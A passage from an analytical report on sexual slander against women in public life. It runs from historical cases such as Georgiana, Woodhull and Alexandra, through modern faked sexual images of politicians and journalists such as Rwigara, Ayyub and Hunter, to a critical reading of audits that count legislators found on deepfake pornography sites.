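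If the satirists wanted to defeat Fox, they failed. He took the second of Westminster's two seats by 236 votes, and the Royal Collection Trust's *The Devonshire, or most approved method of securing votes* says that her canvassing appears to have helped him and that the accusations greatly damaged her reputation. Both could easily be true, since the people who thought worse of her need not have been Westminster voters. Hers is the clearest of the five cases in which slander hurt a woman without achieving its political purpose.

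### Woodhull and Mrs. Satan

Victoria Woodhull, a stockbroker and newspaper editor, announced that she would run for president in 1872. On 17 February that year, *Harper's Weekly* printed a full-page engraving of her by Thomas Nast, the best-known American cartoonist of the time. Nast drew her with horns and wings and a sign promising salvation by free love, the doctrine that adults should be able to choose and leave their partners without legal interference. Behind her, a woman in rags carries two children and a drunken husband up a rocky path and refuses to follow "Mrs. Satan".

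Nast's cartoon attacked an opinion that Woodhull held, so it was hardly sexual slander. In a public lecture she had called herself a free lover with a right to change her love every day if she pleased, and the article beside the cartoon quoted her. The "flash" papers, which men read for news of gambling and prostitutes, came closer to slander by presenting her as a sexually available woman doing a man's job. *Targeting Victoria Woodhull* (Lange, 2025) uses these papers among its sources.

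Nast's cartoon probably reached more people in its day than any of the material about Fulvia or Theodora, and a few of them left dated reactions. Woodhull's cousin wrote to her on the day it appeared, suggesting that she reprint it in her own paper, *Woodhull & Claflin's Weekly*, because nobody could really blame the woman in the picture for wanting to leave such a husband. The *Weekly* answered a week later with an editorial mocking the piety of *Harper's*. Neither response was impartial, but they show that the cartoon could be read in more than one way.

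Lange argues that the cartoon helped Anthony Comstock, a Christian campaigner against obscenity, win public support for pursuing Woodhull. He had her arrested on 2 November 1872, more than eight months after the cartoon appeared. The more immediate cause was that Woodhull and her sister, Tennessee Claflin, had just reported that Henry Ward Beecher, a famous Brooklyn minister who denounced free love, was having an affair with a friend's wife. The sisters spent about a month in jail, including election day, and a jury acquitted them of obscenity the following June. Woodhull probably would not have become president even if she had stayed out of jail, because she was too young to hold the office and Frederick Douglass, whom she had named as her running mate, had never agreed to stand.

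The arrests did affect other women as well as Woodhull, however. She lost allies and spent her energy on legal trouble, and Lange finds that many leading women's rights activists adopted a more conservative public image in the following years. This resembles what researchers now call a chilling effect, in which people say less or leave public life because they fear abuse. But these women also had reason to fear prosecution, because Comstock had meanwhile obtained a stricter federal obscenity law, and they may have disagreed with Woodhull about free love.

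### Alexandra and Rasputin

In August 1915 Nicholas II left the capital to take command of the Russian army in the First World War. His German-born wife, Alexandra, gained much more influence over the government and relied on Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant and healer. Many Russians came to believe, without evidence, that he was her lover, and Rasputin encouraged them to think so. In a biography of Rasputin reviewed by the Lowy Institute, the historian Douglas Smith rejects the claims that the two had an affair, that Rasputin was a German spy, and that he secretly ran the country.

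No single author or publisher started these stories. Courtiers, officers and ordinary people spread them by word of mouth, often mixing claims about sex with claims about treason. Postcards showed the empress and Rasputin together, but imperial censors did not allow them, so printers could sell them openly only after Nicholas abdicated in March 1917. Cards printed after the abdication cannot have helped to cause it, just as pamphlets about Marie Antoinette that circulated after the Bastille fell cannot have contributed to its fall. The spoken rumours, which were certainly common in 1916, are more important here.

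Some evidence suggests that the stories did damage. An account of Rasputin on Literary Hub argues that exaggerated stories of corruption, together with untrue ones about the empress and even her daughters, had demoralised the officer corps, on whom Nicholas would have to rely, before the revolution began. A group of nobles murdered Rasputin in December 1916, with at least one grand duke present, hoping to rescue the monarchy from his influence. The monarchy fell 64 days later, and the Lowy Institute's reviewer thinks the murder almost certainly brought the end closer. Even some of the tsar's supporters who didn't believe the stories were alarmed that so many people were telling them.

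However, Russia had also suffered enormous losses in the war and severe shortages at home. The German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies also collapsed after defeat, without a comparable sexual scandal about the ruler's wife. *Rasputin and the Russian Revolution*, a hostile book from the period, dismisses many of the sexual stories about Alexandra as imaginary but still argues that her conduct and her meddling in politics lost the Romanovs their throne.

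Alexandra's is still the strongest of the five cases for a political effect, because the rumours circulated before the monarchy fell, among people whose loyalty mattered. But during a war against Germany, the claim that a German-born empress was helping the enemy was probably more dangerous than the claim that she had a lover. Soldiers and civilians repeated both stories together, so their effects cannot be separated.

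### Men as targets

Slanderers also attacked men. Julius Caesar's opponents claimed that, as a young envoy, he had been the lover of Nicomedes, king of Bithynia in what is now northern Turkey, and they called Caesar the queen of Bithynia. According to the biographer Suetonius, who wrote more than 150 years later, Caesar's own soldiers sang about it during his triumphal procession in 46 BC. The claim was insulting because it implied that Nicomedes had penetrated Caesar. *Adding Insult to Injury* (2023), a paper on the Perusia bullets, explains that a Roman man of high status was supposed to penetrate others and never let anyone penetrate him. One of those bullets insults Octavian in the same way, threatening his backside and spelling his name as a woman's.

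In 2016 the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford challenged the public to read a worn bullet from the siege. One person reasonably guessed that the insult was about Fulvia, but it named Octavian.

Slanderers mostly accused men of weakness, such as being passive in bed, impotent (as with Louis XVI), or under a wife's control. They usually accused women of wanting too much sex, or of using it to get power they should not have. The two kinds of charge often came together. In the same *Philippic* in which he attacks Fulvia, Cicero calls Antony a catamite, a boy kept for sex, while hinting that she ruled their marriage. Icks shows how the Roman historian Tacitus similarly cast Agrippina, Nero's mother, as the domineering wife of the emperor Claudius, whom he made look like the old fool of a stage comedy.

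A story about a wife was therefore often an attack on her husband too, and Icks thinks that many stories about Roman imperial women began as rumours meant to smear the men around them. The stories about Alexandra were also attacks on Nicholas, since a tsar who supposedly could not stop his wife from sleeping with a peasant did not seem fit to run a war. Stories about husbands were rarely used to attack their wives, and the one about Caesar and Nicomedes does not seem to have been spread to discredit Caesar's wife.

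Woodhull fits this pattern less well, because she was seeking office for herself. Nast also drew a male candidate with the devil that year. In *Satan, Don't Get Thee Behind Me!*, held by the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the Democrat Horace Greeley kneels and begs the devil to help him beat President Grant. Greeley's offence is political and he only asks for the devil's help, whereas Nast draws Woodhull as the devil because of her beliefs about marriage.

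A man could sometimes answer a sexual charge by showing off his virility, as Octavian may have done in his poem, but a woman accused of having too many lovers could not. Georgiana could only deny the kisses, and people kept talking about them after she did. Woodhull openly defended free love and lost allies.

These cases show a clear difference in what slanderers said about men and women, but they are too few, and too unlike each other, to show that women's careers suffered more. Caesar went on to become dictator for life, Octavian became emperor, and Beecher kept his pulpit, although a civil jury in 1875 could not agree on whether he had committed adultery. But Theodora also remained empress until she died, and Georgiana's candidate won. Fulvia and Alexandra did fall from power, but war may explain this, since Fulvia had lost one and Alexandra's husband was losing another.

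### What survived

This material survived for reasons unrelated to whether it was a fair sample of slander. Martial quoted the lines about Fulvia as a precedent for his own obscene poems, and someone in Byzantium copied out Procopius. Collectors prized Rowlandson's prints, and libraries kept *Harper's Weekly*. Icks notes that the reputations of Agrippina, Theodora and the Frankish queen Fredegund each depend largely on one hostile male author. Nothing Fulvia wrote survives.

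Slander that failed left fewer traces. Nobody had much reason to write down a rumour that people forgot after a month, but when a queen or empress fell, the stories people had told about her became worth printing, collecting and explaining. The archives therefore overrepresent slander that preceded a downfall, which makes slander look more powerful than it was. They also omit women who withdrew from public life at the first rumour, before anyone had a reason to keep a file on them.

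The sling bullets partly avoid this problem. Lead lasts well in the ground whatever is written on it, and Archaeology's *Slinging Insults* (2026) lists such bullets among the most common finds on ancient battlefields. So the Perusia bullets are the only source here that survived without anyone choosing it for its importance. They include similar obscenities about a woman and a man, but both were leaders in the same war and the sample is tiny.

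Written slander could also have an effect long after its target had died. When the prosecutor at Marie Antoinette's trial compared her to Agrippina, he was relying on ancient stories that Agrippina had tried to seduce her son, Nero. Tacitus had told one of them nearly seventeen centuries before the trial, about half a century after Agrippina's death.

Later fakes have also entered the record. A 1920 edition of Martial, in a series many students used, carried a note on the Fulvia poem describing an ancient cameo of the scene, with Fulvia naked on a bed and holding Octavian by the arm. Pearse searched for the cameo and found that it had never existed. The picture came from a late eighteenth-century pornographic book by Pierre d'Hancarville, who had invented a collection of Roman gems to illustrate ancient gossip about the emperors. The editor of the newer edition left the note out.

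## Case reports: politicians and journalists targeted with faked sexual images

Historians know Fulvia and Theodora almost entirely from what their enemies wrote. Women targeted with faked sexual images since 2017 have given interviews, filed complaints and kept letters from police, so their side of the attacks is documented. These accounts still depend heavily on each woman's memory and on the few reporters who took an interest.

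### Diane Rwigara, Rwanda, 2017

On 3 May 2017 Diane Rwigara, a 35-year-old businesswoman and women's rights activist, announced that she would run for president of Rwanda against Paul Kagame, who had led the country since the 1994 genocide. Her father, who had helped finance Kagame's party, died in 2015 in a car crash that the family did not believe was an accident. After his death she began to speak publicly about poverty and injustice. Two or three days after her announcement, nude photographs that purported to show her appeared on social media.

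Africanews (2017) reported that an unknown sender first circulated the pictures of Rwigara by email, under a subject line about her "shameless acts". Blogs in Kenya and Nigeria then spread them. Rwigara made no comment for more than a week, then told a regional newspaper that the pictures were manipulated and that she would continue her campaign. She also said that some of her social media accounts had stopped working or disappeared without her knowledge.

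It is still unclear whether the photographs were genuine. Africanews could not establish this in an earlier report, or where they came from. Rwigara told CNN, as repeated in Nile Post's *In Rwanda, Diane Rwigara dares Kagame again* (2024), that they were "altered in Photoshop". If she is right, they were cheapfakes, but the public evidence for that is her word, so the broader term "sexual slander" is safer. Some of her supporters have been careless about this. Freedom Now, which campaigned for her release from prison, writes that nude photos "of her" were leaked, which concedes what she denies.

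Two weeks after the photographs appeared, the Rwandan security authorities had neither taken legal action nor made a statement about them. They pursued Rwigara herself much more actively. An independent candidate needed signatures from at least 600 voters, including 12 in every district. According to Amnesty International's *Rwanda* (2018), the electoral commission rejected her candidacy on 7 July and accused her of submitting forged signatures, which she denied. Kagame won the August election with a reported 98.79 per cent of the vote. In September police arrested Rwigara, her mother and her sister, and prosecutors charged her with forgery and with inciting insurrection, partly over remarks at her own press conferences. She spent a year in jail before her release on bail. In December 2018 a court acquitted her, which DW's *Rwandan court acquits Diane Rwigara* (2018) called a surprise. She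 announced another presidential bid in 2024, and officials again kept her off the ballot over signatures.

Human Rights Watch (2017) says the harassment of Rwigara began with the photographs, and calls them an apparent attempt to humiliate and intimidate her. The timing makes that a reasonable reading, but Ssuuna reported for the Associated Press that it was not clear who had leaked them (*In Rwanda, a young activist challenges longtime leader*). The photographs did not stop her, and she collected her nomination forms on 10 May, within a week of their appearance. The electoral commission ended her campaign, and would presumably have done so without the photographs.

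Ssuuna also mentions that women then held 64 per cent of the seats in Rwanda's parliament, the highest share of any country. Rwandans were used to women in office, but this did not protect a woman who opposed the president.

### Rana Ayyub, India, 2018

Rana Ayyub, a freelance journalist in Mumbai, had critics long before anyone faked a video of her. In 2016 she published *Gujarat Files*, a book about officials' role in the 2002 riots in Gujarat, when Narendra Modi, now India's prime minister, led the state government. She told the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, that accounts supporting Modi had abused her ever since for being Muslim and a woman.

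In April 2018, a parody Twitter account falsely quoted the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub as defending child rapists. Within about a day, people were circulating a faked pornographic video with her face on it, and others published her phone number and home address. Strangers called for her to be raped and murdered, and some told her to leave journalism for prostitution.

Accounts of the first days differ in small ways. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Indian freelancer receives graphic threats following false accusations against her* (2018), written that week, reports that she received three-minute videos through Facebook and Twitter on 23 April. In her police complaint, quoted by HuffPost India (2020), she says she discovered the video on 22 April. A year later she told The World (2019), an American radio programme, about a man who warned her on WhatsApp that he was about to send something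 disturbing. These accounts may all be true, because many people sent her the video. She froze after three or four frames and could not go on watching. She said a careful viewer would have noticed that the hair and body were not hers, but most people would look only at the face.

Ayyub went to a police station in Delhi on 26 April. She says that officers first refused her complaint and told her it was "just a porn video". HuffPost India reports that they registered the complaint only after her lawyers threatened to file it at another station. On 24 May five independent experts appointed by the UN (2018) called on India to protect her. They recalled the recent murder of Gauri Lankesh, another journalist who had received death threats. They said the police had taken ten days to start investigating and had given Ayyub no protection.

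In August an officer in a new unit wrote that Ayyub's screenshots did not include web addresses. Ayyub replied that she had already handed over about ninety pages of material, on paper and on a drive, and that the posts were still online. Her lawyer, Ratna Appnender, left a meeting convinced that the police did not know how to do the work. On 8 July 2020 Delhi police wrote to Ayyub that they had not identified the culprits and were closing the case. HuffPost India checked the 18 Twitter accounts she had listed in 2018 and found 14 still active and 12 of the offensive messages still online. Facebook told The World that it had removed the original video and taken steps to stop it from reappearing.

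Ayyub needed hospital treatment after the video spread, and she stayed off Twitter and Facebook for two to three months because she feared that anything she posted would prompt someone to share the video again. She went back to critical reporting, but said in 2019 that the video had made her much more careful. Hers is the clearest chilling effect in these cases because she says what she stopped doing, for how long and why. She singles out the video as what broke her after ten years of other tactics had not, though the threats and the publication of her address would have been reason enough to go quiet.

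In the week of the attack she told the Committee to Protect Journalists that she suspected no particular organisation, though many of the abusers posted right-wing Hindu views. By 2019 she was saying that members of the ruling party had shared the video and that it was the party's message to her. She does not know who made the video, and the police never found out.

### Cara Hunter, Northern Ireland, 2022

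In spring 2022, Cara Hunter of the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) was defending her seat in the Northern Ireland Assembly for the first time. She had joined the Assembly as the replacement for a member who had died. The Guardian's *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025) recounts that less than three weeks before the election, at her grandmother's ninetieth birthday party, a man she did not know contacted her on Facebook Messenger. He asked if she was the woman in a video going round on WhatsApp, and then sent it to her.

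Journalists now routinely describe this video as a deepfake, but the earliest reports describe a clip from a pornographic film. The Irish Times (2022) reported that the clip was 44 seconds long, came from an American pornographic website, and showed a woman whose face was obscured. The message that carried it also included photographs of Hunter putting up election posters. Another 2022 report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, says trolls falsely claimed that the clip featured her. The BBC's *Creator of fake video of MLA Cara Hunter has not been found* (2025) instead reported that someone had digitally placed her face on another person's, and Hunter has described it the same way.

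In a talk in Vienna, *How A Deepfake Almost Ruined My Political Career*, Hunter (2024) recalled wondering at first whether the video was AI and said that the woman looked "impossibly" like her. She later found the source film by running screenshots through reverse image search, and The Guardian says that this original showed the original woman's face. That suggests the clip was altered, while early reports suggest it was unaltered and falsely labelled as Hunter. The question remains open. It probably made little difference to voters, since the campaign photographs led them to believe the woman was Hunter, but it matters more for law and statistics. If the clip was a cheapfake made without AI, a ban that covers only AI-made images might miss the best-known case in British politics, and counts of deepfakes may wrongly include it.

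Hunter went to the police, who apologised but told her that no crime had been committed and that they lacked the technology to trace the video. The Police Service of Northern Ireland told the BBC that it had received a report on 17 April 2022 and that the law at the time did not allow a criminal investigation. WhatsApp could not help her either, because it encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them.

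Her party advised her to say nothing. She campaigned as normally as she could, with her phone notifications turned off some of the time. Strangers told her they now understood how she had got her position. People she had known all her life crossed the road to avoid her, and a man in the street asked her for oral sex. Some of her family began to believe the story, and she had to explain to her uncle, and later to her father, that the video was fake.

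She held the seat by 14 votes, which made it the most marginal in Northern Ireland. The Guardian asks how the video could not have lost her votes. It probably did lose her some, but nobody polled the constituency about it, so the number could be anything from a handful to several thousand. With a margin of 14, even a small effect could have lost her the seat. Diane Forsyth, a candidate for the rival Democratic Unionist Party, faced a similar smear in the same election, when someone circulated explicit images beside her poster. Voters told her on the doorstep that she was a disgrace, but she also won.

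Hunter spoke publicly after the election and has since become one of the main campaigners for a law against such fakes. *Stormont MLA targeted by deepfake video urges legal clampdown* (Black, 2025) reported that in January 2025 the Assembly passed her motion calling for a review of the law on online violence against women. By then she had received a second batch of fakes, 15 images showing her in lingerie.

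### Giorgia Meloni, Gráinne Seoige and Benazir Shah

Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, has had far more power to respond than the other women. In 2024 news organisations reported that she was seeking €100,000 in damages from a father and son over pornographic videos that used her face. The videos had been uploaded to an American website in 2020, before she took office. Her lawyer called the sum symbolic and said Meloni would donate it to a fund for women who had suffered male violence. The current status of the claim is unclear.

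In early May 2026 a new sexualized image of Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went viral, and she went public about it, according to Wesolowski and Ali (2026) in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW. Italy had by then made it a crime to distribute harmful deepfakes. But Shultz (2026) notes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that the authorities act only when the victim complains, so even a prime minister has to come forward first.

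Unlike the other material, the 2020 videos were uploaded to a website. Press reports said investigators found the two men through the phone used for the upload. Rwigara, Ayyub and Hunter never learned who made the material used against them.

Gráinne Seoige, a well-known Irish television presenter, stood for parliament in Galway West in 2024. During the campaign, people shared an AI-generated pornographic image of her on WhatsApp. *Women politics and AI*, by Elect Her, a British organisation that helps women stand for office, says she tried to suppress what had happened and keep campaigning. She did not win the seat and, as with Hunter, nobody can say how many votes she lost because of the image. She first described the experience at length in January 2026, and now campaigns for stronger rules on the technology.

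In November 2025, an AI-generated video of the Pakistani journalist Benazir Shah spread on social media. The information minister condemned it and promised action against those responsible. Shah declined to bring a case because she was worried about the misuse of cybercrime laws, according to the OECD's *Pakistani Journalist Benazir Shah Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025). One Pakistani newspaper called the clip a dance video, so it may have been milder than the other cases and may not count as a sexual deepfake. Her reason for refusing still applies to more explicit material, because a journalist who has seen a government use a law against her colleagues may not want to give it a popular case in which to use the law again.

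### Timing and messaging apps

Several of the attacks came just as the woman targeted became more visible. Rwigara had been a candidate for two or three days, and Hunter and Seoige were in the middle of campaigns. The video of Ayyub appeared when strangers were already furious with her over a false quotation. Close to an election, attackers also benefit from how slowly institutions work. Delhi police took more than two years to tell Ayyub that they had found nobody. Hunter had less than three weeks before the vote, so even a competent investigation was unlikely to clear her name in time.

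Attackers may not have planned this timing. People forward more material about a candidate during a campaign because they are thinking about her, and reporters are more likely to write about a smear that coincides with an election. Six cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

The material targeting Ayyub, Hunter and Seoige spread on WhatsApp, often alongside open platforms. Because the app is private, each woman depended on someone else to tell her about the material and couldn't know how many people had seen it. Ayyub heard that it was on her father's and her brother's phones. Hunter had been campaigning in one corner of Northern Ireland, but she got messages from Dublin and London, and later from Massachusetts and Manhattan. A forwarded message doesn't show who sent it first, and encryption prevents the company from searching for copies, so police have little to follow unless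 a recipient helps them.

Rwigara's photographs first circulated by email and then appeared on foreign blogs, beyond the reach of Rwandan law. This was closer to the eighteenth-century pattern, in which authors in London wrote for readers in France, than to the spread of images on WhatsApp, where the senders were often the woman's own neighbours.

A researcher who searches websites will not find a file that people passed only from phone to phone. In Hunter's case, a public trace appeared late. That June, she searched for her own name and found a forum where people were asking whether the video was real.

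### Whether to deny it in public

The SDLP advised Hunter to stay silent. Officials said that a press release would put her name next to words like "pornography", that people would start to see her in a sexual light, and that some would go looking for the clip. They said that if 10,000 people knew about the video now, 100,000 would know after she spoke. Hunter feared that voters would take silence as an admission, but she followed the advice.

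The party's figures were a guess, and they don't account for how people hear of the fake. People who first hear of it from the woman's own denial learn at the same time that it is false, while people who receive the clip with a caption naming her do not. If the main harm comes from deception, a denial that reaches 90,000 new people may do little damage, and it may correct many of the original 10,000. If the harm comes from the sexual depiction itself, or from a lasting association with it, every new person who hears of it adds to the harm, even those who believe her. The party's remark about how voters would see her shows that it was worried about the second kind of harm, and about curiosity.

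Whether to speak publicly also depends on how many people already know about the clip, which is hard to tell when it spreads on WhatsApp. If a candidate's uncle has seen it and a bar goes quiet when she walks in, people in her town probably already know, and silence protects her less than her advisers think. Hunter could see this only gradually during the campaign. From what she has since described, the party's advice looks too cautious, though her 14-vote margin could be used to argue either that silence saved the seat or that an early denial would have made it safe.

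A denial is also stronger with proof. Rwigara had only her word against photographs that no journalist could authenticate or disprove. Hunter eventually had the source film, but publishing it would have sent voters to the pornography and exposed the performer, who had probably not agreed to this use of her image either. A newspaper could have compared the film with the fake and reported the match without showing either. That seems the best option for a candidate who finds such evidence before polling day.

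Most of the women delayed speaking publicly about the images. Rwigara waited more than a week, Hunter until after the election, and Seoige for over a year. Ayyub went to the police and to press freedom groups within days, but for a time she avoided the subject of deepfakes in interviews. Few people in India had heard of them, and she feared that explaining them would give men with a grudge the idea of using them. Meloni spoke out almost at once. She had less to lose from the publicity, because she was already well known in Italy and reporters would cover the story whatever she did. A public denial might be the first thing most voters hear about a first-time council candidate.

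When a candidate waits until after the vote to disclose a faked sexual image of herself, reporters cannot investigate it during the campaign, and other candidates get no warning of what may be coming. Waiting may still be right for her, since she has no duty to spend her campaign warning others.

### The women who did not speak

Rwigara sought the presidency again, Ayyub went on reporting, Hunter kept her seat and Meloni remained prime minister. These four cases may understate how often sexual fakes drive women out of public life. A woman who left because of a fake has the least reason to give an interview about it, since the interview would link her name to the fake again. Reporters are also less likely to call her, because she no longer holds office or writes a column.

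Even women who stay in public life rarely speak about being targeted. The Guardian describes Hunter as one of very few politicians to have done so. Shultz searched for sitting members of the EU's national parliaments and found 138 women who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or whose names led to pages connected with them. Only a handful of European legislators have spoken publicly about such an experience, and some of the 138 may not know that the material exists. Reporters Without Borders' *Dealing with Deepfakes* (2026) identifies at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025, and calls these only the visible part of the problem. Many of those deepfakes were advertisements that used a familiar face to sell something, so the figure is not a count of sexual attacks.

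News value affects which cases become known. A margin of 14 votes makes a better story than a margin of 4,000, and a story about a prime minister gets international coverage. A local councillor may get a paragraph in the local paper, or nothing, when a fake of her goes round her town's group chats. English-language accounts, including this one, also tend to repeat the same few names, and each retelling can drift a little from the first reports, as happened with Hunter's video.

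Case reports are much better evidence of how an attack proceeds than of how often one happens or what it causes. The police letter to Ayyub and the police statement about Hunter confirm the parts of their stories that most concern the authorities. Nothing similar confirms how the fakes affected their careers, because each woman faced other pressures at the same time, such as prosecution, death threats or a marginal seat.

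A case can also change after people have written about it. When The Guardian interviewed Hunter in late 2025, her parents wanted her to leave politics because of the abuse and her health. She said she loved the job but did not know whether she had a future in it. The next Assembly election is due in May 2027. If she does not stand, the best-known example of a woman who stayed in politics will have left five years after the video.

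## Counts: which legislators appear in sexual deepfakes, and whom chatbot users target

Cara Hunter learned about the video when a stranger sent it to her. To find out how many other politicians appear in such material, researchers search for politicians' names on websites that carry it. This method, called a site audit, uses a fixed list of names and a fixed list of websites. Unlike case reports, it can show what share of the women in a parliament appear in this material on those sites, and how that compares with the share of men.

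The result depends on both the list of fakes and the list of legislators. A site audit misses fakes that circulate only on WhatsApp and usually misses those posted without the woman's name. A list of sitting members leaves out everyone who lost or resigned, including Gráinne Seoige and any woman who gave up her seat because of a fake.

The three audits of legislators published since 2024 are not independent of one another. Shultz wrote the first European audit, is lead author of the second, and is lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, which audited the US Congress. All three use much the same method, so they share its weaknesses.

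### Congress

In December 2024, the American Sunlight Project published an audit of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress. According to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, its researchers built a custom search engine covering eleven well-known deepfake sites and searched for every member by name, abbreviation and nickname. They found deepfakes of 25 women, nearly 16 per cent of the women in Congress, and of one of the 386 men.

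The American Sunlight Project also counted 35,239 "mentions", meaning places where its search found a member's name. One video could produce several mentions if a site lists it under more than one heading or another site copies it, and a forum post asking for a fake could produce a mention without any image. The group's announcement, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, makes the figure easy to mistake for a number of images because it also uses the word "instances" and its subtitle refers to tens of thousands of "pieces" of abuse. The total works out at about 1,355 mentions for each member found, but the number of fakes can't be calculated from it.

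The group also reported that women were 70 times more likely than men to appear. Only one man appeared, so finding a second would have cut that ratio by about half. Party and home state made no difference, but younger members were more likely to appear.

Most of the material disappeared from the sites soon after the researchers told the members' offices what they had found, and the researchers could not explain why. A search a few weeks later would presumably have given a much lower count, so each of these audits shows only what was online on the days of the search.

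### Two audits in Europe

Shultz ran the second audit for Agora Digitale Transformation, a think tank in Berlin. Between 16 and 20 July 2026 he searched for 5,872 members of the 27 EU countries' national parliaments, about 94 per cent of the total, counting only the lower house where there are two. He left out vacant seats, and independent and non-binary members, who were too few for the statistics. His list of 160 domains was much longer than the American one and included sites for "celebrity leaks" and for intrusive candid pictures of women in public life. He searched through Google's programming interface and did not download any material. Thirty-six of the domains produced a hit.

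Shultz also searched for 100 invented names to check whether the sites generated a page for any name. Seven matched the names of real adult performers, and the other 93 returned no results. Shultz concludes that the hits on politicians reflect targeted activity. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a site's owner could have copied a whole list of prominent people from a public source without picking out any of them. Each hit also needs checking, because a real politician may share a name with a performer, as seven of the invented names did.

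He found 138 women and nine men, from 22 of the 27 countries. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, then applied the method to the European Parliament, which the July search had not covered. Between 26 and 30 September they searched 200 domains for all 720 members and found 50, of whom 46 were women and four were men. The 46 were roughly one in six of the Parliament's women. The 50 came from all the major political groups.

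### "Depicted in or associated with"

The Agora researchers describe these politicians as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The second half of that phrase covers most of them. In the audit of the European Parliament, the researchers sorted each hit into one of five categories:

| Category | What the search found | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Live image | A manipulated sexual image of the member that a site was hosting | 8 |
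| Gateway page | A page about the member with a link to a nudifier | 22 |
| Findable result | An active page under the member's name, source pictures, or a forum request for a fake | 11 |
| Leftover record | A search entry whose content has gone or never existed | 37 |
| Seized site | A search entry from a site that the authorities had shut down | 26 |

The figures add up to 104 because many members fall into more than one category. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in a live manipulated image.

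A gateway page is a web page about a named person that links her portrait or biography to a nudifier. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) also reports that several of the pages rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts. Such a page can exist without anyone having made a fake. A visitor who follows the link may make one and keep it on his own computer, where no audit will find it, so eight is probably too low a count of the women who have had fakes made of them.

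The count of 50 is probably too high. Forty-six of the 50 had search entries left over from content that was no longer online, including entries from seized sites. For the larger of the two categories of leftover entries, the researchers say the content may never have existed, because some site owners put politicians' names on their pages only to attract searches.

The July audit used six similar codes. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that Shultz directly found fake sexual images or video in only 38 of the 147 cases. Not all of those 38 are sexual deepfakes in the strict sense. Shultz thinks fewer than ten may be the result of ordinary photo editing, and one is a downloadable model of a politician's likeness, not a picture.

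Other reporters lost the distinction. ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper, states that all 50 members of the European Parliament had appeared in fake pornographic images. The researchers share the blame for this, because their own heading says that deepfake pornography "affected" 50 members and the July audit has the title *Who Gets Deepfaked?*

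The distinction also changes the comparison between the two audits. The wide count includes about 16 per cent of women in the European Parliament and 7 per cent of women in national parliaments. For live images alone, the rates are roughly 3 per cent (eight of about 280 women) and 2 per cent (38 of about 1,890), and with so few cases that difference could easily be chance. Most of the gap in the wide count therefore comes from gateway pages and search entries, and the longer list of sites may have added to it.

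### How large the gender gap is

Shultz's best-known figure is that women were 33 times more likely than men to appear in sexual deepfakes, and readers can nearly reproduce it from the raw rates. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives these as 7.3 per cent of women and 0.2 per cent of men. If 138 women are 7.3 per cent, the list had about 1,890 women and about 3,980 men. The nine men who appeared are 0.23 per cent of 3,980, and 7.3 divided by 0.23 is about 32.

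Shultz's figure of 33 is an odds ratio, which differs slightly from a ratio of rates. The odds of appearing are the number of people who appeared divided by the number who did not. For women that is 138 divided by 1,752, or 0.079. For men it is 9 divided by about 3,970, or 0.0023, so the women's odds are about 35 times the men's. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when the outcome is rare, as it is here. In Congress, where one woman in six appeared, the ratio of rates is about 62 and the odds ratio about 73, so "70 times more likely" slightly overstates the difference in risk.

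The remaining step, from 35 to 33, comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers a person's odds of appearing while holding the others fixed. Shultz included gender, age, political leaning, whether the member is or was a cabinet minister or party leader, and whether the country has a law specifically on deepfakes. He also included migration background, which he guessed from members' names with an online tool and admits is difficult to assess across so many countries. The figure of 33 therefore compares a woman with a man who is like her in all the other respects. Ordinary logistic regression tends to exaggerate differences when very few people in one group have the outcome, so he used Firth's correction, which pulls extreme estimates back. The adjusted ratio is close to the raw one, so the other characteristics explain little of the gap between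 women and men. The model does not include how many photographs of a politician are online or how often people search for her.

The gap is much more certain than the exact size of the ratio. A standard approximation from the raw counts puts the European odds ratio between 18 and 68, a wide range because the estimate depends on only nine men. The same calculation for Congress gives a range from about 10 to more than 500. The European Parliament audit found four men out of about 440, which makes the ratio of rates there about 18. These three results do not show that the gap is wider in the United States, or that it is closing.

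Some of the gap may also come from the choice of sites. Shultz's list included sites devoted to candid pictures of women, and a list with more sites specialising in men might have turned up more male politicians. But the gap is wider among live images than in the wide count. Eight of the nine men in the July audit appeared only in leftover search records that an ordinary user could not find, so at most one of the 38 politicians in live images was a man.

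Women who were or had been ministers or party leaders were also substantially more likely to appear than their junior female colleagues, and the pattern is too strong to be chance. Shultz interprets this as a penalty for public standing that falls on women and not men. Search demand could explain the difference in seniority, since people search for ministers more than for backbenchers and site owners want visitors. It doesn't explain why male ministers, whom people also search for, hardly appear.

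### Countries with and without laws

Before the July audit, Shultz had run a smaller study of about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies, using two dozen sites. He reported preliminary results in a post for the European Digital Media Observatory. Gender was again by far the strongest predictor, while seniority predicted little. Members in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear in them, which he took as a sign that a clear ban can deter.

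In the larger audit, seniority became important, and countries with specific laws no longer had lower exposure. Shultz attributes the second result to weak enforcement, not to a failure of the laws themselves. According to Tech Times UK, the researchers pointed out that countries differ in how they prosecute, how fast material comes down and how much they spend on enforcement. Weak enforcement may be the explanation, but the audit didn't measure it, and the result would look the same if the laws themselves did not work.

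The result would also look the same if the laws worked but the comparison could not detect their effect. For a question about national laws, the useful sample size is 27 countries, not 5,872 people, and the 22 countries with any cases had an average of six or seven each. In a parliament with 40 women, two extra cases would raise the rate by five percentage points. Some of the laws are also very new. Italy's dates from October 2025, nine months before the search, while a gateway page or leftover search entry may be years old.

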